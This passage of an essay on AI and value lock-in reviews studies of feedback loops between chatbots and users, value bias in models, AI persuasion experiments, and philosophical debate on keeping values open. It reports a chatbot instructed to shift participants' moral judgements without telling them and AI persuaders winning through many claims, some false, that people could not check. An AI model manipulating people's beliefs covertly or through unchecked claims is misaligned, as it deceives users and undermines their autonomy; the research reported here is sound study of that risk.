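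With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues warn that millions of users would not necessarily cross it more easily, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when the crowd is larger. The model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from other sources.

The model fits moral questions less well, because its unknown number has a true value that people can measure, and no measurement can settle a moral question such as what we owe the dead. The model shows how a group could become certain for bad reasons, which is worrying on any subject, but it doesn't show that the group's values would get worse.

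### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions, and the "people" then revised theirs. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions on this started in two camps but clustered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. However, copies of one model may agree more readily than people do, especially when their instructions tell them how far to trust the expert.

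The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree of related clusters, and picked out those about morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were:

diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*S*) / log *T*

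*T* is the number of concepts in the tree, and *S* is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both members of a randomly chosen pair. In a tree of a million, diversity would be 0.5 if that cluster always held a thousand concepts. It would be 1 if the two members of a pair were always unrelated and 0 if they were always identical.

Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. People may have moved routine tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt this explains the difference on moral and political topics.

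The study's better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards at all three testable switches. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn suggests that the new version contributed to it. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions were also associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two.

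Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for, and three dates are a small sample. The measure also captures what people write about rather than what they believe. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate would look similar, while a thousand users who share the same views but write about many topics would look diverse. The study also did not test whether the new versions had learned from people influenced by the older ones, which the loop requires.

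### Whose values the models express

If models pull people towards particular values, it matters which ones. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's two scales. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

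Those models are now old, and one developer's products can't represent the whole industry. Models from different developers also show signs of a shared outlook. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes tests in which models from different companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas.

A pull towards tolerance and personal freedom, which many readers would call progress, could make values in Pakistan more like those in Canada simply because developers had more English text to train on, without anyone in Pakistan having heard a better argument.

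### Writing and stories made with AI

Experiments on writing give clearer evidence of narrowing. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a reason to use the AI, but those stories were also more like one another.

Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) studied Indians and Americans who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI suggested how to continue their sentences, the two groups' writing became more alike, mainly because the Indians' writing moved towards American styles.

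These were short exercises, and stories with similar plots or phrases can have different morals. Still, stories can change what people think their neighbours accept, as the radio dramas in Rwanda did. If many writers get their first idea from the same few models, unusual ways of life may appear in fewer stories.

### How far conversations change moral opinions

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports that participants followed moral advice from AI even when they said they trusted it less than human advice. They moved towards the AI's judgement especially when its advice appealed to duties instead of the best overall outcome.

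Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models. In one study, a model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Giving good reasons was no more persuasive than giving no reasons, though absurd reasons may have put people off. They conclude that users defer to an answer if it seems good enough.

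This fits poorly with Eriksson and Strimling's theory, in which positions gain support because people find the arguments for them more convincing. If people defer to a model whether or not it gives reasons, opinion will move towards whatever the model recommends, which would be closer to prestige bias.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that tried to change people's judgements without telling them. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a 9-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among participants who returned two weeks later, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up, while low ratings rose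 from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but their own tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings. Another weakness of the design is that unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. The stable ratings of the comparison acts are not enough to rule it out, though, because their average was near the middle.

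Much larger experiments on political opinions suggest that most of the change fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, a person or an AI tried to persuade participants to agree with one of ten positions on British policy. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Of the participants who initially disagreed, 48 percent ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

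The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

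Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's view that adults usually return to a settled outlook. But 1.9 points is a lot for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

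In both experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue for. The results show that models can change people's opinions, but a persuasive model narrows the range of opinion only if it pushes people towards the same view. Teng and colleagues' chatbot did so because they had told it to move everyone towards the middle. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could skew public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

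### Training models to follow moral change

Some researchers have tried to build models that keep up with changing values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train 18 models, a small one and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The models stand in for people of their time. When asked how God and the king are related, the thirteenth-century model answered that the king is accountable to God, while the twenty-first-century model answered that it depends on the culture.

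The researchers measured each model's values with about 5,100 questions and used the results to set three tasks for an AI:

- **Follow:** keep its values close to those of each century as it arrives.
- **Predict:** use the centuries seen so far to get close to the values of later ones.
- **Coevolve:** learn from simulated people while also influencing them, and bring those people closer to later centuries' values.

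They compared two approaches. The first retrains the AI on the current century's preferences. The second extends past trends and trains the AI on the preferences projected for the next century. For the second approach, suppose people preferred answer B in one century (−1) and answer A in the next (+1). A straight line through these points gives +3 for the following century, so the comparison favouring A appears three times in the training data.

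Extending trends helped very little. The best scores on the prediction task were 31.7 out of 45 for the first approach and 31.3 for the second, and on the third task they were 38.6 and 39.0. Extending the trend should have worked much better if values had strong momentum, whereas the best forecast for a random walk is its present position.

The test is too crude to show that moral history was a random walk. The texts are almost all in English, and a modern AI system cleaned them and put them into modern English. The historical models were also built from modern ones. The researchers call their results exploratory and accept that the models reflect historical values poorly.

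A more basic problem is that the "progress" score measures only how close an AI or its users come to the values of later centuries. It assumes that later values are better, although the researchers call their approach value-neutral because it doesn't assume in advance which way values will move. A system built this way while judicial torture was spreading in Europe could have earned a high score by learning to approve of torture. The researchers acknowledge that extending trends can't easily produce new moral concepts, such as sexual harassment.

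The lead researcher, Tianyi Qiu, later led the Lock-in Hypothesis study, which tries to detect the feedback loop instead of training models to counter it. That study still lists methods of preventing lock-in as future work, and points out that current training methods treat people's ratings as if models could not influence them.

### What developers say about moral uncertainty

Developers also try to shape their models' values directly. Anthropic, in the constitution it published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to treat moral questions as open, spread their confidence across different ethical views, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also says it expects to revise the document. OpenAI puts more weight on neutrality in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells the assistant not to steer users towards its own agenda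 and to describe the main views on contested questions fairly.

These policies should make it less likely that a model presses one moral view on everyone. But they describe what the companies want, and companies can revise their models' values for bad reasons as well as good ones. Even-handedness is also a moral outlook, and the balanced answer that the thirteenth-century model's successor gave about God and the king would have shocked many believers in 1500.

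In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on training models to have human values and found that most did not define values. Many treated values as whatever people prefer when they choose between two answers. Smart and colleagues also note that researchers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to produce training examples and judge answers. If so, a change in people's values might take longer to reach the models.

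### Replacement, competition and user control

The first argument against narrowing is that models change quickly. WildChat, which covers about a year, includes three versions each of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A model that loses its users within months has little time to entrench anyone's values, and its developer can correct a bias in the next version. But each new model can also learn from people who used the last one, which is how the feedback loop works. Replacing models protects variety only if developers correct for the earlier models' influence or draw on sources it has not reached.

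Competition between companies helps preserve a range of values if their models differ. Hackenburg and colleagues used models from four companies and found that the accuracy of the models' claims varied widely, so the models are not interchangeable. But companies train on much of the same public text, and Smart and colleagues note that many researchers rely on the same ready-made goals of being helpful, honest and harmless. As in Galton's problem, these shared influences mean the models are not fully independent. If five companies' models had biases with a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, they would count as only about 1.2 independent models.

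Users can also ask for other views. Tao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a simple instruction often works, and the persuasion experiments show that models can argue for positions their developers did not choose. But this doesn't help people who don't think to ask. Qiu and colleagues add that a model fitted to each user could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Differences between people might then survive even if each person became harder to persuade. But in their mathematical model, one person alone with an AI crosses the threshold only if λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, which requires far more trust than a crowd needs.

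Shared training data weakens these protections but doesn't remove them. The data includes both Quaker attacks on slavery and slaveholders' replies, so a model trained on it can express either view. The models are alike mainly in the answers they give when nobody asks for another view, and developers can change those answers in later training. Whether developers do so depends on what they and their customers want.

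A randomised trial would test narrowing better than the WildChat data does. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users, and note that chatbot companies could run larger experiments. To test the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to measure people's opinions as well as the topics they discuss, and follow those people until a model trained on their conversations had replaced the first one.

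## Whether past moral change is a reason to keep values open

Someone who is content with present values might welcome a technology that stopped them from changing. The usual argument against this comes from history:

1. Past societies held gravely mistaken values.
2. Our own society probably does too.
3. The processes that corrected past errors could correct ours.
4. Lock-in would stop those processes.
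5. Locking in present values would therefore be a serious loss.

The fourth premise needs little defence, because value lock-in by definition makes later correction very unlikely. The first three are easier to doubt.

### Errors that past societies did not notice

The selection problem weakens the first premise, because people tend to approve of whatever values they inherit. William MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be glad of the "moral progress" that followed. The premise is therefore safest for practices that fail a test that doesn't assume present values. Slavery is one, since its defenders relied on false claims about Africans. Counting only such practices shortens the list of past errors, but slavery alone lasted thousands of years, and many people who accepted it thought of themselves as decent.

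Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments for the second premise. The first is that almost every known society has had serious moral blind spots, so ours probably does too. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but were proud that they had abolished human sacrifice. Abolishing it was real progress, but they couldn't see how much more remained. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

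His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose that for each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or doing so little about world poverty, we are 95 percent confident that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

The 5 percent risks are only illustrative, and the result depends on how the possible errors are related. If we are either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance of having made no catastrophic error is 95 percent. If at most one of the 15 practices can be catastrophic, that chance falls to 25 percent. Williams thinks many possible errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

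A society can't avoid moral errors just by being cautious. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, legal abortion is a catastrophe, but if they don't, a culture that teaches women to continue unwanted pregnancies disrupts many lives for no good reason. Williams concludes that a society should get better at discovering its errors and be ready to change quickly when it finds them.

He assumes moral realism, but the argument doesn't need it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people who reject realism can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Present values could be mistaken by that standard too.

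### Whether the causes of past progress would continue

The third premise is the weakest. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are not ready to build extremely powerful AI because they are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and overconfident. He hopes that a long period of self-correction might fix this, mainly because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on such flaws before. But if we don't know what caused the progress, we can't tell whether it would continue.

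MacAskill and Moorhouse make the strongest case that past moral change might not be a reason to keep values open. None of their three explanations for the spread of liberal values gives reason to expect further progress after AGI. If the values spread in a single wave that began partly by luck, there may be no second wave to correct what the first missed. If liberal societies did well because industrial economies needed free and educated workers, they would lose that advantage once AI did the work. And if countries adopted liberal values under pressure to conform, so that they could trade and avoid war, they had no reason to go beyond what their partners expected.

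Some causes of moral change don't depend on human labour. After AGI, people could still notice false claims and contradictions, and Eriksson and Strimling's model requires only that people discuss moral questions and that some of them care mainly about harm and fairness. But every survey that supports their theory comes from a world that needed human workers, so the evidence shows that moral correction could continue after AGI, not that it probably would.

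### Victims who cannot speak for themselves

Many victims of past mistreatment helped to end it. Enslaved people revolted, workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some of the most important remaining moral errors may concern beings that can't do any of this.

Farmed animals are the clearest example. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign for themselves. Human campaigners have won them some protections, but factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. It grew in the same decades that other excluded groups made their greatest gains.

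Future people can't speak for themselves either. Some views hold that it is good to create more happy lives, but people who never exist can't complain that they were left out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of total utilitarianism, which judges a future by the total wellbeing in it. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might therefore see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, though hardly anyone else considers it a moral error.

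Mistreatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems that can feel or have interests, would be even harder to recognize, because their makers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy serving people. Enslaved people's escapes are evidence that slavery was wrong, but the contentment of digital minds designed to like servitude would be little evidence about whether it was acceptable to make them that way.

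### Why reflection might not lead to the right values

Even if people thought hard about these questions, they might not reach the right answers or act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is a problem whether or not moral realism is true.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for everyone to find. But there is no reason to expect it to match what people already want, and many might find it strange or even repellent. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily motivates a person, at least somewhat, to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning moral truths that would demand a lot of them, just as some avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If it doesn't, people may accept those truths without acting on them.

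If realism is false, the right values for each person might be those they would hold after thinking carefully in the way they prefer. People would find it easier to care about the result, but would have less reason to agree, since they start with different intuitions and have different ideas about which arguments should change their minds. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, or what kinds of mind should have them.

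People now agree on the value of goods such as health and wealth, but this provides little reassurance because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, someone who values pleasure might aim for constant bliss, while someone who values the satisfaction of desires might find that life empty. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If two people's views each take independent random steps of one unit along a line, the typical distance between them is about 4.5 units after 10 steps and 45 after 1,000.

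Reflection can bring people's moral views closer together by correcting factual errors, so its effects are not entirely random. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very high standard by asking whether humanity will reach a future at least half as good as the best it could feasibly achieve, which they think requires getting many details right. Ending factory farming would require much less agreement. Their argument is therefore better evidence that keeping values open won't lead to an ideal future than that it won't improve on present values.

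### Reasons for hope

MacAskill and Moorhouse also take seriously several reasons to expect better values after AGI, including that people would have much better advice. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could settle some of these disputes and point out errors in reasoning.

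But people might not want advice that challenges their basic beliefs. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Good arguments may also fail when the listener's starting point is too different from the speaker's. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

A second reason is that the richer people are, the less they gain from spending more on themselves, so people with even a weak wish to help others might eventually spend most of their money doing so. The behaviour of the rich so far gives this only limited support. Billionaires own about $16 trillion and, at a return of 5 percent, could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give away about $50 billion a year. They might also spend new fortunes on extending their own lives or outdoing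 rivals.

The third reason is that people who care about later generations may save more, and perhaps have more children, so their values could gradually become more common. But people might make the most important decisions before this had much effect, and patient people can also pursue bad causes.

These considerations, along with the possibility of bargaining between people with different values, made MacAskill more optimistic. He once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of its future was less than 1 percent of what it could be. His personal estimate is now 5 to 10 percent.

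### When open values get worse

Values that are open to improvement can also become crueller, as they did when judicial torture and forced labour returned in Europe. Anyone who expects moral change to be random has a further reason to worry about keeping values open, because random drift away from our current values would look like decline to us.

Whether keeping values open is worth the risk depends partly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that locking in present values would produce a future worth 10 points. Keeping them open gives a 20 percent chance of a future worth 60, a 50 percent chance of one worth 10, and a 30 percent chance of one worth nothing. The expected value of openness is then 12 + 5 + 0, or 17 points, which is better than lock-in. If the worst outcome is instead worth −50 because it contains terrible suffering, the expected value falls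 to 2 points and lock-in looks better. A protection that prevented only the suffering, bringing the worst outcome back up to zero, would return the expected value to 17 points, better than either lock-in or complete openness.

In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader suggests using the values of 2026 as a limit on later change. The reader argues that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some extreme ideology would probably have taken over. But the reader acknowledges that if earlier societies had done the same, they would probably have required wives to obey their husbands.

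A permanent ban on slavery is a better candidate for locking in. The Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war, would have done the opposite. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and later amendments could not have restored it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. But we might be wrong too, so his argument seems to count against a permanent ban.

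Mistakenly banning slavery forever would do less harm than mistakenly making it permanent. If slavery were somehow acceptable, a permanent ban would deprive society of some wealth and convenience, whereas permanent slavery, if slavery is wrong, would condemn millions of people to bondage. People could also still argue against a ban, while slavery silences those with the most reason to object.

The wording of a permanent ban on slavery would still matter. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. If the amendment were unchangeable, this exception would be permanent too. A ban written today would have to say whether it covered digital minds. Leaving them out forever could be a terrible mistake, but including every AI system could forbid harmless uses of software. It would be safer to make only a minimum permanent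 and let later generations extend it.

A protection may only need to be hard to change. Suppose repeal requires a majority in three votes held ten years apart. If a repeal driven by a brief wave of hatred has an independent 10 percent chance of passing each vote, its chance of passing all three is 0.1 percent. A well-founded reform with an 80 percent chance each time would pass all three about half the time. Delay helps much less against a cruel ideology that lasts for decades, because the votes would not be independent.

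The ban on slavery suggests choosing other protections by whether they help people find and escape errors. Freedom of speech and the right to leave a society do this, but a rule that couples must marry before living together doesn't. Neither freedom would help beings that can't object, such as chickens, so these beings would need more direct protection.

### The long reflection

The long reflection would give humanity time to debate its values. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord places it after humanity has reduced the risk of destroying itself and before it takes any bold step that could lock in much of the future. Other supporters have suggested that it last anywhere from centuries to a million years.

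Hanson (2021) objects in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that irreversible changes are common. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the combined result may be too hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require something like a world government. People might also get used to a world in which little happened except debate, and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. Felix Stocker similarly asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had spent 10,000 years on philosophy together would want to stop.

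Ord replied in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He would let ordinary change continue and delay only radical steps, such as building AI far more capable than people or spreading through the galaxy, until people had shown that the risk was low or found a safer way. He doesn't want a formal structure, because it could trap people in a mistake. He imagines that the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society of the past three thousand years would continue for perhaps thousands more.

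This answers the charge that the reflection would freeze society, but it makes the proposal depend even more on the third premise. Ord is optimistic because of the progress he sees in those three thousand years, but the selection problem applies to that record too. Even if he is right about the past, the process may not work the same way in a society that holds back its most powerful technologies. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and improve morally. Ord's version reduces this risk, because most technology could still advance.

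Ord would make humanity safe first and then reflect. Dai doubts that such flawed people can make themselves safe before they have corrected their flaws, because they might follow a persuasive but mistaken argument or end the process too early. If he is right, people would have to start correcting themselves while the risk was still high.

### The lock-in paradox

People must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox." A guarantee of free speech, for example, keeps debate open only if the government of the day can't abolish it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* also quotes him suggesting international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

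MacAskill sees another advantage in guarantees against value lock-in. If everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values, there would be less pressure on each to lock in their own first, and rival powers might develop AI more carefully.

Hanson objects that an authority able to enforce the long reflection could also freeze values. The same objection applies to limits on competition between countries, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks this risk. For example, a regulator that can decide which countries have grown too large can also use that power against countries whose values it dislikes. Even honest officials might come to see their own values as the ones worth protecting.

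Hanson's worry has some historical support. Eric Schliesser notes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. He also asks who gave MacAskill and his allies the authority to act as legislators for humanity. They could answer that they are only making proposals, which others can reject. But enforcing a proposal would require real authority, and future people can't consent to it.

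Ord prefers what he calls the bare minimum of binding international rules, just enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This would give an enforcer fewer excuses to interfere, but the enforcer might still need intrusive inspections and overwhelming force, because a country that secretly built advanced AI could gain an enormous advantage. Several independent bodies could share these powers, which would make abuse harder but could also slow their response to a real violation. The paradox is therefore a real problem, and how serious it is depends on whether people can detect and stop dangerous projects without creating a power that nobody else can stop.

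### Plural societies

MacAskill would also preserve different kinds of society so that people could compare them. For example, he suggests building charter cities to test different laws and forms of government. Hanson supports more experiments with policies and institutions, but Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls the charter cities idea "extremely quixotic" and probably counterproductive.

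The case for variety among societies doesn't depend on charter cities. If a mistake affects only one society, people can still learn from the others, and societies provide better evidence about which norms work when they are independent. But they can't remain fully independent if people are free to copy one another and move between them, and that freedom allows good norms to spread.

A harder problem is how much a plural world should tolerate. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) distinguishes wanting a plurality of values from accepting deep moral disagreement. MacAskill hopes that open-minded and exploratory values will guide the future, but many people hold closed-minded views. A plural world that welcomed only open-minded societies would exclude much of humanity, and Schliesser expects those people to resist.

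Tolerating every society would leave some people without protection from their rulers. Guaranteeing a right to leave would help adults, but young children and animals couldn't use it. Some common minimum, such as a ban on slavery, would therefore need to apply everywhere, and someone would again have to enforce it.

### Bargaining between moral views

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most promising route to a very good future. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

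Bargaining could also help beings that have no vote. Suppose digital workers produce most of the world's income, and treating them well would cost 1 percent of the total. A minority that earns 5 percent of the total and cares enough about the workers could pay the whole cost and keep four-fifths of its own income.

Britain made a similar bargain when it compensated slaveholders for abolition. A weakness of bargaining is that it starts from the power people already have, so those who do harm can demand payment to stop.

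They can also threaten harm just to extract concessions. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering matters more than happiness. They think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, but doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably did so.

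Some disagreements are also hard to settle by trade. Two groups that want to use the same resources to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group that mainly wants to protect nature. The deal over the galaxies works because the majority is satisfied with a small share.

Finally, the people with the best values need to be among those bargaining. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right moral view. If ten people picked at random held all the power, there would be about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them held that view. With 10,000 people, at least one almost certainly would. Those who gain power are not a random sample, but the calculation shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse see concentrated power as a major obstacle.

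One argument against a pessimist trying to seize power before anyone else does is that one person can hardly affect the outcome. Someone who started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. That person could probably do more good by improving a future in which many others would come to share the right values.

### Commitments that expire

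Permanent rules are most dangerous when the people who write them know little about their effects. Williams's example is the American ban on alcohol. The Eighteenth Amendment wrote the ban into the Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to impose one, so later politicians, who had seen how it worked, needed another amendment to end it. Williams recommends that legislatures use sunset clauses, under which a policy ends unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

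MacAskill also lists explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep options open. They would suit decisions about new technologies particularly well. For example, countries might agree not to settle other star systems for 50 years, then decide again with better information. People who disagree about the final goal could still accept such a delay, because none of them would have to give up their own goal.

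Expiry dates are less suitable for basic protections, because nobody should have to win a vote every 20 years to avoid being enslaved. A temporary agreement also preserves a choice only if the parties can still make it when the agreement ends. If one country used the 50 years to become far stronger than the others, it could let the agreement lapse and settle the stars alone.
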